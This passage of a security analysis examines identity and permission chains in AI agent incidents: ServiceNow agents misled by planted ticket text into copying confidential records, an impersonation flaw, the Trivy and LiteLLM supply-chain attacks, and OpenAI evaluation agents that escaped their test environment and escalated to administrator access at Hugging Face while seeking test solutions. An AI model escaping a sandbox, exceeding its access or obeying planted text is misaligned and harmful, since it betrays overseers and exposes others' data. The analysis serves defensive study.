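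It is also unclear how long the borrowed rights last. Microsoft promises in its technical documentation not to keep the user's credentials after completion. According to its *Security Overview*, it stores the user's token with the approval and uses it "for the duration of the task". These statements are consistent if completion means the end of the whole task. But a repair may involve several actions, and the user may have read the description of only one.

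Microsoft's general advice on AI agents suggests a stricter approach. Microsoft recommends delegated access when a signed-in user asks the agent to do something, and warns against using a service's own identity to get around the user's permissions. With the fallback, the request may come from the agent, after an alert that no user triggered. Because the agent tries its own identity first, a user with few rights may get an action done with permissions that only the agent has. This is the ambient authority that Hardy identified as the source of the confused deputy problem.

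Microsoft recognises this danger in its account of the redesign, which states that the environment may narrow a caller's authority but the agent must never widen it. The caller's role should determine which tools, memory and credentials are available before the model starts reasoning. This includes shared memory, because one user could teach the agent a habit that later affects an Administrator's session. These principles are sound, but the documented order of identities doesn't obviously follow them.

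In November 2026, Microsoft previewed a newer version of the agent for debugging in Azure Container Apps, a service that runs customers' applications. The agent uses only the identity of the person who started the session, whose credentials stay in the browser. It can suggest a fix but can't change anything, so a person has to carry the fix out. Azure deletes the sandbox when the session ends.

### Which changes need approval?

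In its account of the redesign, Microsoft says that in production the agent can read freely, needs human approval to make changes, and is blocked from deleting anything. These limits are stricter than those of the Autonomous mode in Microsoft's documentation, so they may apply to Microsoft's own deployment and not to every customer's.

Microsoft wants to replace the rule with a separate program that assesses each action by what it does, what it affects and whether the evidence is current. Restarting a disposable test machine could then go ahead, while shutting down an important server with two safety checks missing would wait for an engineer. The program would directly address the mistaken shutdown, but it would be less reliable against a false diagnosis in the style of AIOpsDoom, where the evidence is current and appears to support the repair. Microsoft calls the program the least settled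 part of its design.

It also admits to gaps it has since closed. In one case, the agent could perform a blocked action through a different tool that the checks didn't cover. The mistaken shutdown also took a path that the approval policy didn't intercept.

### The changes of November 2026

At its Ignite conference in November 2026, Microsoft announced previews that widen the agent's reach. One gives each agent an Entra Agent ID, a type of identity made for AI agents, so security staff can manage it alongside their company's other agents. Microsoft blocks these identities from receiving certain high-risk permissions in Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to its cloud services.

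New connectors let the agent investigate systems in Amazon's and Google's clouds. Microsoft avoids storing keys for these clouds by using identity federation, in which one cloud accepts a sign-in from another. In Amazon's cloud, for example, the agent's Azure identity takes on a role that determines what the agent may do. This leaves no stored key to steal, but whoever controls the Azure identity can also reach the other cloud. Customers can limit the damage by giving each Amazon account its own narrow role, but all the Amazon connections share the same tool and approval settings. A team that relaxes approval for a test account therefore relaxes it for production too, where only the role's permissions still limit what the agent can do.

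Agents can now also ask other teams' agents for help. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent* (2026) gives an invented example of an online shop whose checkout slows down at night. The checkout team's agent traces the problem to a network gateway it cannot access, so it sends its findings to the networking team's agent. That agent finds a recent configuration change and suggests undoing it. A networking engineer approves, and the rollback runs with permissions that the networking team controls.

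Several controls limit the checkout agent in this example. Both teams have to set up the connection, each agent accepts requests only from callers its team has approved, and the checkout agent never gains access to the gateway. Still, the request adds a command link between the agents, and the findings add a data link. Entra ID can confirm which agent sent the findings but not whether they are true. If planted text had misled the checkout agent, the networking agent would start its investigation from a false diagnosis sent by an approved agent.

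## ServiceNow: a low-privilege AI agent that calls on stronger ones

Microsoft's agents can ask another team's agent for help only after both teams have set up the connection. Agents on ServiceNow, a cloud platform that companies use to run their IT support, can find helpers without this setup. About 8,400 organisations and 85% of the Fortune 500 use ServiceNow, according to AppOmni (2025), which sells security software for such platforms. In November 2025, AppOmni showed that a user with hardly any permissions could exploit the agents' search for helpers by writing text in a support ticket.

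Employees open tickets to report faults or order equipment, often through a chatbot called Virtual Agent. Support staff work through the tickets, and automated workflows handle routine requests such as password resets. ServiceNow has added AI agents that sort tickets, update records and run workflows. It first sold them as Now Assist and calls them ServiceNow Otto in its newer documentation.

### How one agent finds another

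An agent that can't finish a task asks for help from the Orchestrator, a coordinating program that ServiceNow's *Understand the Now Assist AI agents* describes. The Orchestrator looks for the most suitable agent and the platform passes the task on. Nobody has to put the two agents in the same workflow beforehand. AppOmni found that three conditions have to hold:

- The language model behind the agents supports discovery. Both models that customers could choose at the time did.
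- The two agents belong to the same team. ServiceNow puts all agents that a customer publishes to the same chat assistant into one team.
- The agent that would help is discoverable. ServiceNow switches this on when the customer publishes the agent.

A customer who publishes two agents to the same assistant therefore creates command links between them, perhaps without realising it. Any agent in a team can potentially call any other, so a team of ten has up to 90 links (10 × 9), and an eleventh agent adds up to 20 more.

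### The two tickets

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's chief of security research, published two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets and categorises them. The other, the Record Management agent, can also create and change tickets. He then set up an ordinary user who could open tickets but not read other people's. The attack went as follows:

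1. The ordinary user opens a ticket and plants text in its description. The text presents copying a confidential ticket as a necessary part of handling this one.
2. The administrator asks the first agent to categorise the new ticket.
3. The agent accepts the copying as part of its task. It has no tool for changing records, so it requests help.
4. The Orchestrator finds the Record Management agent, which copies the confidential text into the user's ticket.
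5. The user opens the ticket and reads it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores text that takes effect later, when somebody else's agent reads it, and never interacts with the agent directly. The false log entries in the AIOpsDoom trials worked in a similar way, but the ServiceNow attack needs an account that can open tickets.

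### Whose permissions apply

| Step | Whose permissions apply | What they allow |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the ticket | The ordinary user's | Opening tickets and reading one's own |
| Categorising it | The administrator's | Reading any ticket, with the first agent's tools |
| Copying the confidential text | The administrator's | Changing tickets, with the second agent's tools |
| Reading the result | The ordinary user's | Reading one's own ticket |

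Unless a customer configures them differently, ServiceNow's agents run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction. The first agent therefore already had the administrator's permissions, and only its tools were limited. Let P be the set of actions the administrator may take, and let T₁ and T₂ be the actions that the two agents' tools can perform. Alone, the first agent can do anything in P ∩ T₁. If it can call the second agent, this grows to

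P ∩ (T₁ ∪ T₂).

The formula doesn't include the attacker's own permissions. If the attacker started the agent, P would be an ordinary user's permissions and the copying would fail, so the attacker has to wait until someone with more rights uses the agent on the ticket, which support staff do all day.

In the identity graph, the ticket gives the ordinary user a data link to the first agent, which has a command link to the second, the Record Management agent. The data becomes a command when the first agent treats a sentence in the ticket's description as a requirement of its task and sends a request based on it. The Record Management agent then receives an instruction from a teammate on behalf of an administrator, and a permission check on that instruction will pass. The agents act as a confused deputy, and the attack needs no credential link because nobody steals a password.

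Customers can also give an agent a fixed identity with its own roles, which ServiceNow calls an AI user. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* recommends this only where an agent needs more rights than the people who start it. P is then the AI user's permissions no matter who starts the agent, so an attacker may no longer have to wait for an administrator. ServiceNow checks that the person who starts an agent may use every agent and tool assigned to it. This check limits who can set off the chain, but it doesn't detect whether text in a ticket has changed the task.

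### Is it a flaw if everything works as documented?

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello partly agreed. In a statement that The Hacker News published, he said he was alarmed because the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" but the expected result of certain default settings.

ServiceNow's position has some merit. Its access rules correctly stopped the ordinary user from opening the confidential ticket, the administrator was entitled to read one ticket and change the other, and customers control all the settings involved. But the customer had also decided that this user must not read that ticket, and the user read it, so the combined system has a security flaw even if no component has a bug. The documentation is also a weak defense, since ServiceNow had to clarify it after AppOmni's report.

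ServiceNow seems to have judged a similar result more severely when its own staff produced it. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that an internal security team talked an agent that handles routine personnel requests into changing employees' salaries. The article treats this as a gap in permissions rather than a failure of the model.

A vendor that acknowledges a behaviour as a flaw usually fixes it for everyone, as IBM and Red Hat did with their excessive permissions in Kubernetes. If the vendor calls the behaviour intended, each customer has to find the settings and change them.

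Shared teams and discoverable agents are defaults, as AppOmni emphasises, but by its own account the attack works only if the tools run without human approval. AppOmni doesn't establish that the tool for changing tickets ran that way by default, and in a later AppOmni test, the same agent's tool for creating records did wait for approval. A customer who had kept the default settings was therefore exposed to one agent calling another, but not necessarily to every harmful action that could follow. Costello warned that organisations that hadn't examined their settings were "likely already at risk", but offered no survey of customers to support this.

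### The recommended settings

AppOmni recommends supervised execution for any tool that can change records or send email. The tool then runs only after the user approves the action, so the stronger agent cannot change a record on its own. An administrator who asked for a category and sees a request to overwrite a description has a good chance of noticing. The protection is weaker when the planted action resembles the requested task. A tool left unsupervised because it is read-only can also still fetch confidential text.

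The second recommendation is to leave the autonomous override off, which is the default according to ServiceNow's list of system properties. When it is on, tools that should wait for approval run without approval. Leaving it off does not cut any link by itself, but it prevents one setting from cancelling all the approvals that a customer has configured tool by tool.

Separating agents into teams by duty removes the command link. The Orchestrator searches only the team attached to the channel where the conversation started, so the categorising agent can't find the Record Management agent if it is in another team, and T₂ drops out of the formula. The planted text can still mislead the first agent into misusing its own tools, for example by giving an urgent fault the wrong category. Separation also blocks legitimate requests for help across teams. Administrators can also choose which chat assistants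 can discover an agent, as ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* explains.

The last recommendation, monitoring, does not cut any link but may expose an attack early enough to limit the damage. AppOmni suggests comparing the original task with the tools the agents used. Categorising one ticket shouldn't involve copying text from another, so this comparison would probably have caught Costello's attack. It would be less useful for an open-ended task such as resolving an incident, which may legitimately involve many records.

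ServiceNow's "kill switch" for runaway agents is no substitute. By default, it only warns, and only after at least 25 records have each triggered agents five times within one observation window. Costello's attack involved two records, too few to reach that default threshold.

AppOmni sells a monitoring product for this problem, AgentGuard, and launched it for ServiceNow on the day it published the research. ServiceNow confirmed how the agents behave, so AppOmni's commercial interest is no reason to doubt the attack. AppOmni's claim that AgentGuard stops such attacks in real time deserves more caution, because the launch announcement gives no detection rate or figure for false alarms.

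None of the four measures removes the data link from the ticket to the first agent, because an agent that categorises tickets has to read what users write in them.

### CVE-2025-12420: giving orders as somebody else

AppOmni disclosed a second attack in January 2026 that needs no planted text. The attacker impersonates an administrator and gives an agent orders directly.

ServiceNow confirmed, in a description that appears in NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, that someone without an account could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The description doesn't explain what part AI agents played, so this section relies on AppOmni for that half of the attack.

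ServiceNow lets outside chat programs send messages to Virtual Agent, and had added similar connections for other companies' AI agents. AppOmni found two weaknesses in these added connections. They used the same secret for every customer to prove they were genuine, and they matched the sender to a ServiceNow account by email address alone. Anyone who had the secret and knew an administrator's email address could therefore send messages as that administrator.

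AppOmni considered the impersonation fairly harmless on its own, because the replies went to an address the attacker didn't control. But Virtual Agent also had an internal function that could start any active AI agent the impersonated user was allowed to use, even one the customer had never published to a chat channel. In AppOmni's test, the attacker used this function to start the Record Management agent, which created a new account and gave it the administrator role.

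The agent's tool was in supervised mode and required approval both times. This didn't stop the attacker, who was already posing as the person whose approval was needed and could send the confirmation without seeing the request. Supervision protects against planted text because a real administrator sees the proposed action. Protecting against impersonation would require approval through a separate channel that the impostor can't use.

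Separate teams wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker started the powerful agent without going through a weaker one. The attacker used the shared secret and an email address to take on the administrator's identity (a credential link), then used the administrator's ordinary access to command the agent (a command link). Requiring a second sign-in check before connecting an outside sender to an account would have cut the credential link. AppOmni recommends this check, along with reviewing new agents before they go live and removing unused ones. Removal matters because an agent that a customer had installed and forgotten was still available to the attacker.

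AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later, ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the Record Management agent. It fixed most of the systems it hosts on the same day and gave updates to customers who run their own. ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. Removing the agent takes away the tool AppOmni used in both of its demonstrations, but customers can build agents that are just as powerful.

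### What has changed in the defaults

Since December 2025, ServiceNow has required anyone setting up an agent that runs as its user to choose which of that user's roles it can inherit, according to Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee. This restriction, called role masking, carries over from a workflow to the agents and skills it uses. Unlike supervision or separate teams, it shrinks P. An agent restricted to ticket-handling roles couldn't make anyone an administrator, even if an administrator had started it. It might still copy one ticket into another, since handling tickets requires both reading and changing them.

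ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents*, from March 2026, warns that agents inherit all of a user's roles unless a particular system property is set to true, so customers need to confirm that the restriction is in force.

Newly activated systems on ServiceNow's Australia release also refuse access to any agent that has no explicit access rule. Existing customers who upgrade have to opt in. The change helps against users who find a forgotten agent by accident, but it would not reliably have stopped either of AppOmni's attacks, because both ran under an administrator's identity and an access rule would normally let an administrator in.

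Human approval remains optional. According to ServiceNow's *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, updated in September 2026, customers choose for each tool whether to use supervised mode.

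## From a security scanner to an AI gateway: Trivy and LiteLLM

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used program through which companies connect to AI models. They altered Trivy, a security scanner that many organisations run automatically whenever they build software, so that it stole passwords and keys during the build. One of the stolen keys was very probably the token for publishing LiteLLM. Unlike the attacks on ServiceNow's agents, this one did not require deceiving a language model or impersonating an administrator. In October, an attacker compromised LiteLLM again by a different route, despite controls that its developers had added after the first attack.

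### Why a scanner was near the keys

Most software contains many components that other people wrote. A vulnerability scanner lists these components and looks up each version in databases of known flaws. Programmers add components often and researchers keep finding new flaws, so teams have the deployment pipeline run the scanner after every change. Trivy is an open-source scanner maintained by Aqua Security. The project offers two ready-made pipeline steps on the code-hosting site GitHub: setup-trivy, which installs the scanner, and trivy-action, which runs it.

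A scan needs to read the code and perhaps download a few files. Other steps in the same pipeline need credentials, such as keys for the company's cloud or a token for publishing the finished software. If all the steps share one environment, the scanner can read those credentials too. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the altered scanner searched more than 50 file locations on machines that organisations ran themselves. On GitHub's machines, it read secrets from the memory of the program running the pipeline.

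### Why a gateway holds so many keys

An AI gateway is a server between a company's applications and the AI models they use. An application sends its request to the gateway with a key the gateway issued. The gateway checks the key, chooses a model, attaches the company's key for that model's provider and forwards the request. This lets a company track spending and change providers without rewriting its applications.

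BerriAI's LiteLLM can run as a gateway or as a library inside another program, and it works with more than 100 model services. A Korean forum post, PyTorchKR's *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), points out that the gateway collects the provider keys in one database, so a break-in on one server can expose all of them. Without a gateway, each application would need its own copies of the keys, which would be harder to track and replace and could leak from more places.

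### The chain in March

1. In late February, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automation on GitHub and took a privileged token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident and replaced credentials on 1 March, but the attackers still had access afterwards.
2. On 19 March, they published a malicious version of the scanner, Trivy 0.69.4, and replaced the code behind most versions of the two pipeline steps.
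3. Pipelines that ran the altered software sent their secrets to the attackers.
4. On 24 March, someone used a stolen credential to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the main public library of Python packages.
5. These versions searched the machines they ran on for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. On a gateway server, these could include the keys to every model provider.

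Links 1 and 2 rest on Aqua Security's investigation and the Trivy maintainers' GitHub advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026). The connection between links 3 and 4 is partly inferred. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says only that its developers "believe" the attack began with Trivy. Dholakia and Jaff's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) explains that this could have happened because BerriAI's pipeline always fetched the newest Trivy and had its publishing tokens in the environment where the scanner ran. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) treats the theft through Trivy as established. The explanation fits the dates and the pipeline's setup well, but none of these accounts includes a log of the token being stolen.

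| Altered software | Available from (UTC) | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Trivy 0.69.4 | 19 March, 18:22 | About 3 hours |
| trivy-action, 76 of 77 version labels | 19 March, 17:43 | About 12 hours |
| setup-trivy, all 7 version labels | 19 March, 17:43 | About 4 hours |
| Trivy 0.69.5 and 0.69.6, on Docker Hub only | 22 March, 15:43 | About 10 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March, 10:39 | 40 minutes (LiteLLM) or 2 hours 32 minutes (PyPI) |

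PyPI's figure for LiteLLM is more credible. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. It estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, which would be only 68,000 installations of all versions in 40 minutes.

The malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group. Aqua Security noted that the name could be a false flag but thought the attribution plausible because the code resembled the group's earlier tools. According to Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the same campaign spread malware through npm, a library of JavaScript packages, and compromised another scanner, Checkmarx's KICS, before it reached LiteLLM. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that Australian police charged two alleged members of the group in August.

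### Who lost data?

The best-documented victim is the European Commission, which lost data through Trivy, not LiteLLM. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, found that an attacker obtained a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud on 19 March and began looking for more secrets the same day. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later. By then the attacker had access to data from websites of up to 71 clients, 42 of them inside the Commission. A second criminal group, ShinyHunters, published about 92 gigabytes of compressed data on 28 March, including names, email addresses and the content of some emails.

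CERT-EU attributes the theft to Trivy "with high confidence" because the dates match, the malware targeted Amazon credentials, and the Commission had been running a compromised version. The stolen key also granted management rights over other Commission accounts, but investigators found no sign that the attacker had moved into them.

SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists the AI company Mercor as the first organisation to confirm publicly that it was a victim of the campaign. The security company CloudSEK estimated that 2,500 organisations and over 430,000 pipelines were affected, but SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that these figures are a reconstruction of who was exposed and need independent verification. The download count is also a poor measure of victims, because one pipeline may download the same package many times a day.

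### Why a hash is safer than a version label

A pipeline that uses someone else's step has to specify a version, usually with a label, such as 0.34.2, that the project's maintainers have attached to a particular state of the code. On GitHub, the maintainers can later move that label to different code, and so can anyone who steals their credentials. The attackers did this to 76 of trivy-action's 77 labels. Pipelines that had specified the same version for years received malicious code the next time they ran, with no change to their settings.

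The change was hard to notice because the attackers copied the author, date and description of the original code. The malware also ran before the genuine scan, which then gave its usual results.

A hash is a fingerprint calculated from the content. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and there is no known practical way to write malicious code that matches the hash of an existing version. A pipeline that specifies a hash therefore gets exactly the code its owners chose, or an error, while one that specifies a label gets whatever code the people who control the project last attached to that label. Specifying the hash, known as pinning, prevents the maintainers from delivering new code to the pipeline until its owners decide to update.

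Pinning only protects the components it covers. Before 9 April 2025, trivy-action fetched setup-trivy by label. An organisation that had pinned trivy-action to a hash from before that date got a clean copy of it, but that copy could still download the malicious setup-trivy.

GitHub also lets maintainers lock a release so that its label can't move. The Trivy team had turned this on in early March, and the advisory credits it with protecting the one trivy-action label that the attackers left alone. Aqua Security offers another possible explanation, that the attackers used the code behind that label as their template and moving it might have drawn attention. Aqua also warns that GitHub displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions. The attackers may have locked those versions after altering them, which would have kept the labels pointing to the malware.

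With LiteLLM, the malicious code arrived under new version numbers, so pinning an older version was enough to avoid it. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version automatically. BerriAI's official container image pinned its dependencies and was not affected. PyPI still recommends a lock file, which lists every dependency with its hash, including indirect ones. Covering indirect dependencies matters here because many AI agent frameworks install LiteLLM without the user asking for it.

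Pinning keeps out new malware but also keeps old flaws in place. After the attack, LiteLLM's developers verified version 1.82.6 as clean and advised customers to stay on it or an earlier version until a safe release appeared. Dholakia and Jaffer later disclosed in *Security Update* that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 had a flaw in how the gateway checks keys. A customer who followed the advice and then forgot to update would have been exposed to it.

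A less rigid option is a cooldown, which makes the installer ignore any package published in, say, the last three days. That is much longer than the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. PyPI advises combining a cooldown with a scanner that lets urgent security fixes through. A cooldown also relies on someone else finding the malware during the wait. PyPI received 13 user reports about LiteLLM, the first 79 minutes after the upload. A cooldown based on the stated age of the code would not have helped with trivy-action, because the attackers had forged the dates.

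### A scanner that cannot publish

BerriAI's pipeline ran every step in one shared environment and stored the publishing tokens as fixed values that any step could read. Dholakia and Jaff's remedy was to separate unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing into four isolated environments. An altered scanner could then steal only what was in its own environment, which need not include a publishing token.

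In the identity graph, this removes the credential link from the scanner to PyPI. It would probably have broken the chain between links 3 and 4 even if BerriAI had kept fetching the newest Trivy. It also protects against any tool that is compromised later, whereas pinning works only if the pinned version is clean. A malicious scanner could still report that dangerous code is safe, but this would give an attacker much less power than publishing code.

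The same reasoning applies to the European Commission case. CERT-EU recommends checking whether pipelines can reach cloud credentials and limiting any credentials they need to the minimum permissions. A key that could only read one website's files would have been far less useful to the attacker than one with management rights over several accounts.

### Publishing without a stored token

PyPI's usual tokens are long-lived, so a thief can use one weeks after stealing it. As an alternative, PyPI offers Trusted Publishers, which works roughly as follows:

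1. The maintainers tell PyPI which workflow, or automated procedure, in which code repository may publish the package.
2. When that workflow runs, the hosting platform gives it a signed statement of its identity.
3. PyPI checks the statement and issues a token that expires soon afterwards.
4. The workflow uploads the package with that token.

The pipeline no longer stores a publishing token that a scanner could steal. Each token covers one release, similar to the per-call tokens in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which each cover one command. The method still needs isolated environments, because malware inside the approved workflow could request its own token.

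With Trusted Publishers, each package can carry a signed record of the workflow that published it, so users can check where it came from. In March, the attackers uploaded their packages directly to PyPI, while the source code on GitHub stayed clean. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026) emphasises the danger of such a mismatch. A direct upload would lack the expected record.

BerriAI adopted Trusted Publishers after the March attack. On 21 October 2026, its official release pipeline published a malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 anyway.

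### The second attack, in October

The October attack started with another AI operations tool, an experimental BerriAI platform where AI agents wrote code and proposed changes to the company's repositories. Wang (2026) explains in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that somebody accidentally published a file containing the platform's master key on 27 May. Staff soon removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.

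On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found the GitHub token that the agents used to submit their work. The token belonged to the owner of BerriAI's GitHub organisation, not to a service account with narrow permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. The attacker then ran workflows that collected other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

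The attacker tried to make the release process fetch the package from a malicious repository but couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the restriction. A release also normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in BerriAI's office. BerriAI had relaxed this rule that week to speed up bug fixes, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

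Trusted Publishers could not have stopped this, because the request came from the right workflow. PyPI verifies which workflow sent the request, but not whether an intruder has changed what that workflow builds. The result was much like the tampered SolarWinds update. Keeping the approval rule might not have helped either, since, as Wang concedes, an owner could have removed it, but the attacker would at least have had to make another conspicuous change.

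A narrower token for the agents would have been the most effective control. If the token had only let them propose changes to a few repositories, the leaked master key would have let the attacker do only the same, and someone else would still have had to approve every proposal.

PyPI offered the malicious version for about an hour and three-quarters, and altered container images remained available for almost an hour longer. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run. Criminals do this to use expensive models at the victim's cost. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

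### Replacing every credential, in the right order

Both projects had an early warning and failed to shut out the attacker completely. Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials after the first incident, but did so over several days. Their advisory raises the possibility, without confirming it, that the attackers used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets as the team created them. If an intruder can still read the place where a team stores its secrets, each replacement may give the intruder a fresh copy. It is safer to revoke all the old credentials before issuing new ones, although this means stopping the pipeline for a while.

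The clean-up after the attack on 19 March was incomplete. Three days later, the attackers published two more Trivy images using separately stolen Docker Hub credentials, and somebody made Aqua Security's internal repositories public.

BerriAI's failure in May was simpler. The master key was still valid at the attacker's first recorded use of it, 136 days after it was published. The European Commission had to disable both the stolen key and a new one, which the attacker had used the stolen key to create for an existing user.

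After the October attack, BerriAI removed every member from its GitHub organisation except one account it was confident the attacker had not reached. It then began revoking all tokens for its internal systems and outside services, including tokens with no sign of theft.

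## Hugging Face in July 2026: machine credentials shared between clusters

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public, had to replace every credential its infrastructure used, even on clusters that no intruder had entered. The intruders were AI agents from an OpenAI security evaluation that had left their test environment. They were looking for the solutions to their test and had guessed that Hugging Face might host them. Over one weekend, they started in a program that processes datasets and gained administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters, mostly by using credentials and permissions that the company had set up itself.

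### Workers that open strangers' files

Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face. Programs called workers open the uploaded files and convert them so that visitors can view the first rows or search the dataset without downloading it. A configuration file in each dataset tells the worker where the data is and how to read it. The uploader writes this file, so any user can supply input to a worker in a production cluster.

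Hugging Face's summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, describes two ways the agents exploited this link. In the first, the configuration named files on the worker itself as the data, and the worker, acting as a confused deputy, read them for the uploader and returned their contents. No foreign code ran, but the agents got the worker's source code and its environment variables, which included cloud keys and a database password. Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses had blocked earlier attempts to send the worker to an internal address, but the list did not apply to local files.

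In the second, the agents hid code in a field that the worker treated as a template, and the worker ran it. The agents eventually ran code on 41 workers, according to OpenAI's technical report.

### From one worker to other clusters

Machines in a cloud can have their own identities. When a machine needs to download software, for example, it gets temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service, so nobody has to store a password on it. But the pods on the machine may be able to reach the same service. Datadog Security Labs' *EKS cluster allows pods to steal worker nodes' AWS credentials* explains that an attacker who controls a pod in Amazon's Kubernetes service can then take the machine's credentials. By default, these let the attacker download every container image in the account and list the account's computing resources. Azure's Kubernetes service also lets all pods reach the metadata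 service by default. Microsoft's *Block pod access to the Azure Instance Metadata Service (IMDS) endpoint (preview)* describes an option to block this access, which is available only in preview.

Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) and Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) give the clearest accounts of the agents' route through Hugging Face. Both take their details from Hugging Face's timeline. Times are in UTC.

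1. **Worker to machine.** On 11 July, the agents took the machine's credentials from the metadata service and logged in to the cluster as that machine. This identity was fairly weak. OpenAI reports that when one agent tried to read the cluster's secrets with it, the cluster refused.
2. **Machine to storage driver.** Machines in Kubernetes request tokens for the service accounts of the pods they run. The agents requested tokens for a storage driver, which connects pods to disks. The tokens were valid for 24 hours, and the driver had permission to create pods throughout the cluster.
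3. **Storage driver to root.** At 19:53, they used that permission to start a pod with access to all of a machine's files, which gave them root, or unrestricted control of the machine. They did the same on eleven machines.
4. **Root to cluster secrets.** At 20:23, they read a single secret object that contained 136 production keys.
5. **Secrets to the company network.** At 21:23, they used one of these keys to connect a machine they controlled to Hugging Face's private network. The same key worked repeatedly, and they enrolled 181 devices with it in all.
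6. **Secrets to other clusters.** At 22:43, they used another of the keys to reach an internal connector, a service that gives access to many clusters. Within one second they were administrators of two.
7. **Secrets to the code host.** At 23:08 the next day, they obtained a token for an automated account on GitHub that could change some of the company's private code.

Companies divide their systems into clusters partly so that an intruder in one can't reach the rest. Hugging Face undid this division by giving the connector a single credential for all the clusters it served. That credential also belonged to a built-in group with unrestricted rights, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) calls a provisioning error. The connector listed about 54 destinations. If all of them shared the credential and each stored a copy, an intruder could get from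 any one to any other, much as any agent in a ServiceNow team can call any other. That would make 54 × 53 = 2,862 credential links.

Delinea reports that Hugging Face found the agents had reached most of the clusters that accepted the shared credential, whereas OpenAI describes administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. The accounts may differ because Hugging Face is counting the clusters where the credential worked, and OpenAI those where it could confirm what the agents did. OpenAI says the agents took under 13 hours to go from first running code on a worker to having control across several clusters.

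Encrypting the stored secrets would not have helped. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it, so this kind of encryption protects only against someone who steals the disk.

### Why a signing key is worth more than a token

The stolen secrets included the private key that Hugging Face used to sign identity tokens. As in the SolarWinds attack, anyone who had the key could forge tokens without leaving a trace in the issuer's log.

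A stolen token represents one identity, carries the permissions its issuer gave it, and expires. Someone with the signing key can forge new tokens, choosing the identity and expiry date of each, for as long as other services trust the key. Many tokens also name the service they are meant for, which stops a thief from using them elsewhere, but a forger can fill in the right name. A valid signature may still not be enough to get in, since a service can check a token's other details or consult a separate list of permissions.

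According to Delinea, Hugging Face's July timeline reported only that the agents had used forged tokens to read their own private datasets. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file belonged to CyberGym, a set of security exercises.

Hugging Face has since replaced the key, but replacing a signing key doesn't immediately invalidate tokens a thief has made with it. Services check signatures with the matching public key, and many keep a copy of that key for hours. A forged token works at a given service until it expires or the service drops the old public key, whichever comes first. Hugging Face therefore needs to know how long each service keeps its copy, and trackr.live suspects that most companies have never written this down.

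A safer design keeps the private key in special hardware or a cloud service that signs tokens on request and never releases the key. But an intruder who takes over the program that requests signatures could still get any token signed. So trackr.live recommends putting a small, separate program in front of the key to check the identity, purpose and lifetime of each token.

### What the agents reached

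Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* replays 17,613 actions that agents took over about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's systems. The action count includes only what investigators could recover from logs, so the true number may be higher. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

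Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, apparently containing test exercises and solutions, but found no access to other customer content. The agents also used the password from the worker to read an internal database, but the company found no changes to it and no bulk copying. OpenAI adds that they downloaded four private code repositories. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* found that they had also searched the company's internal Slack messages. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, and the company verified that its published software was clean.

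Several controls demonstrably worked. Delinea lists them from the timeline:

- The machine's cloud role refused every request to change something.
- The agents made 84 attempts on the credential store and cluster keys, all of which failed.
- The main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses on a private link, and two attempts to reach it timed out.

This is much better evidence than Rackspace provided, because the investigators can cite failed attempts. The light damage is weaker evidence, because the agents were looking for test answers, and Fortune reports that all their destructive cloud requests were dry runs, which simulate an action without carrying it out. A saboteur with administrator rights on the same clusters could have done far more harm.

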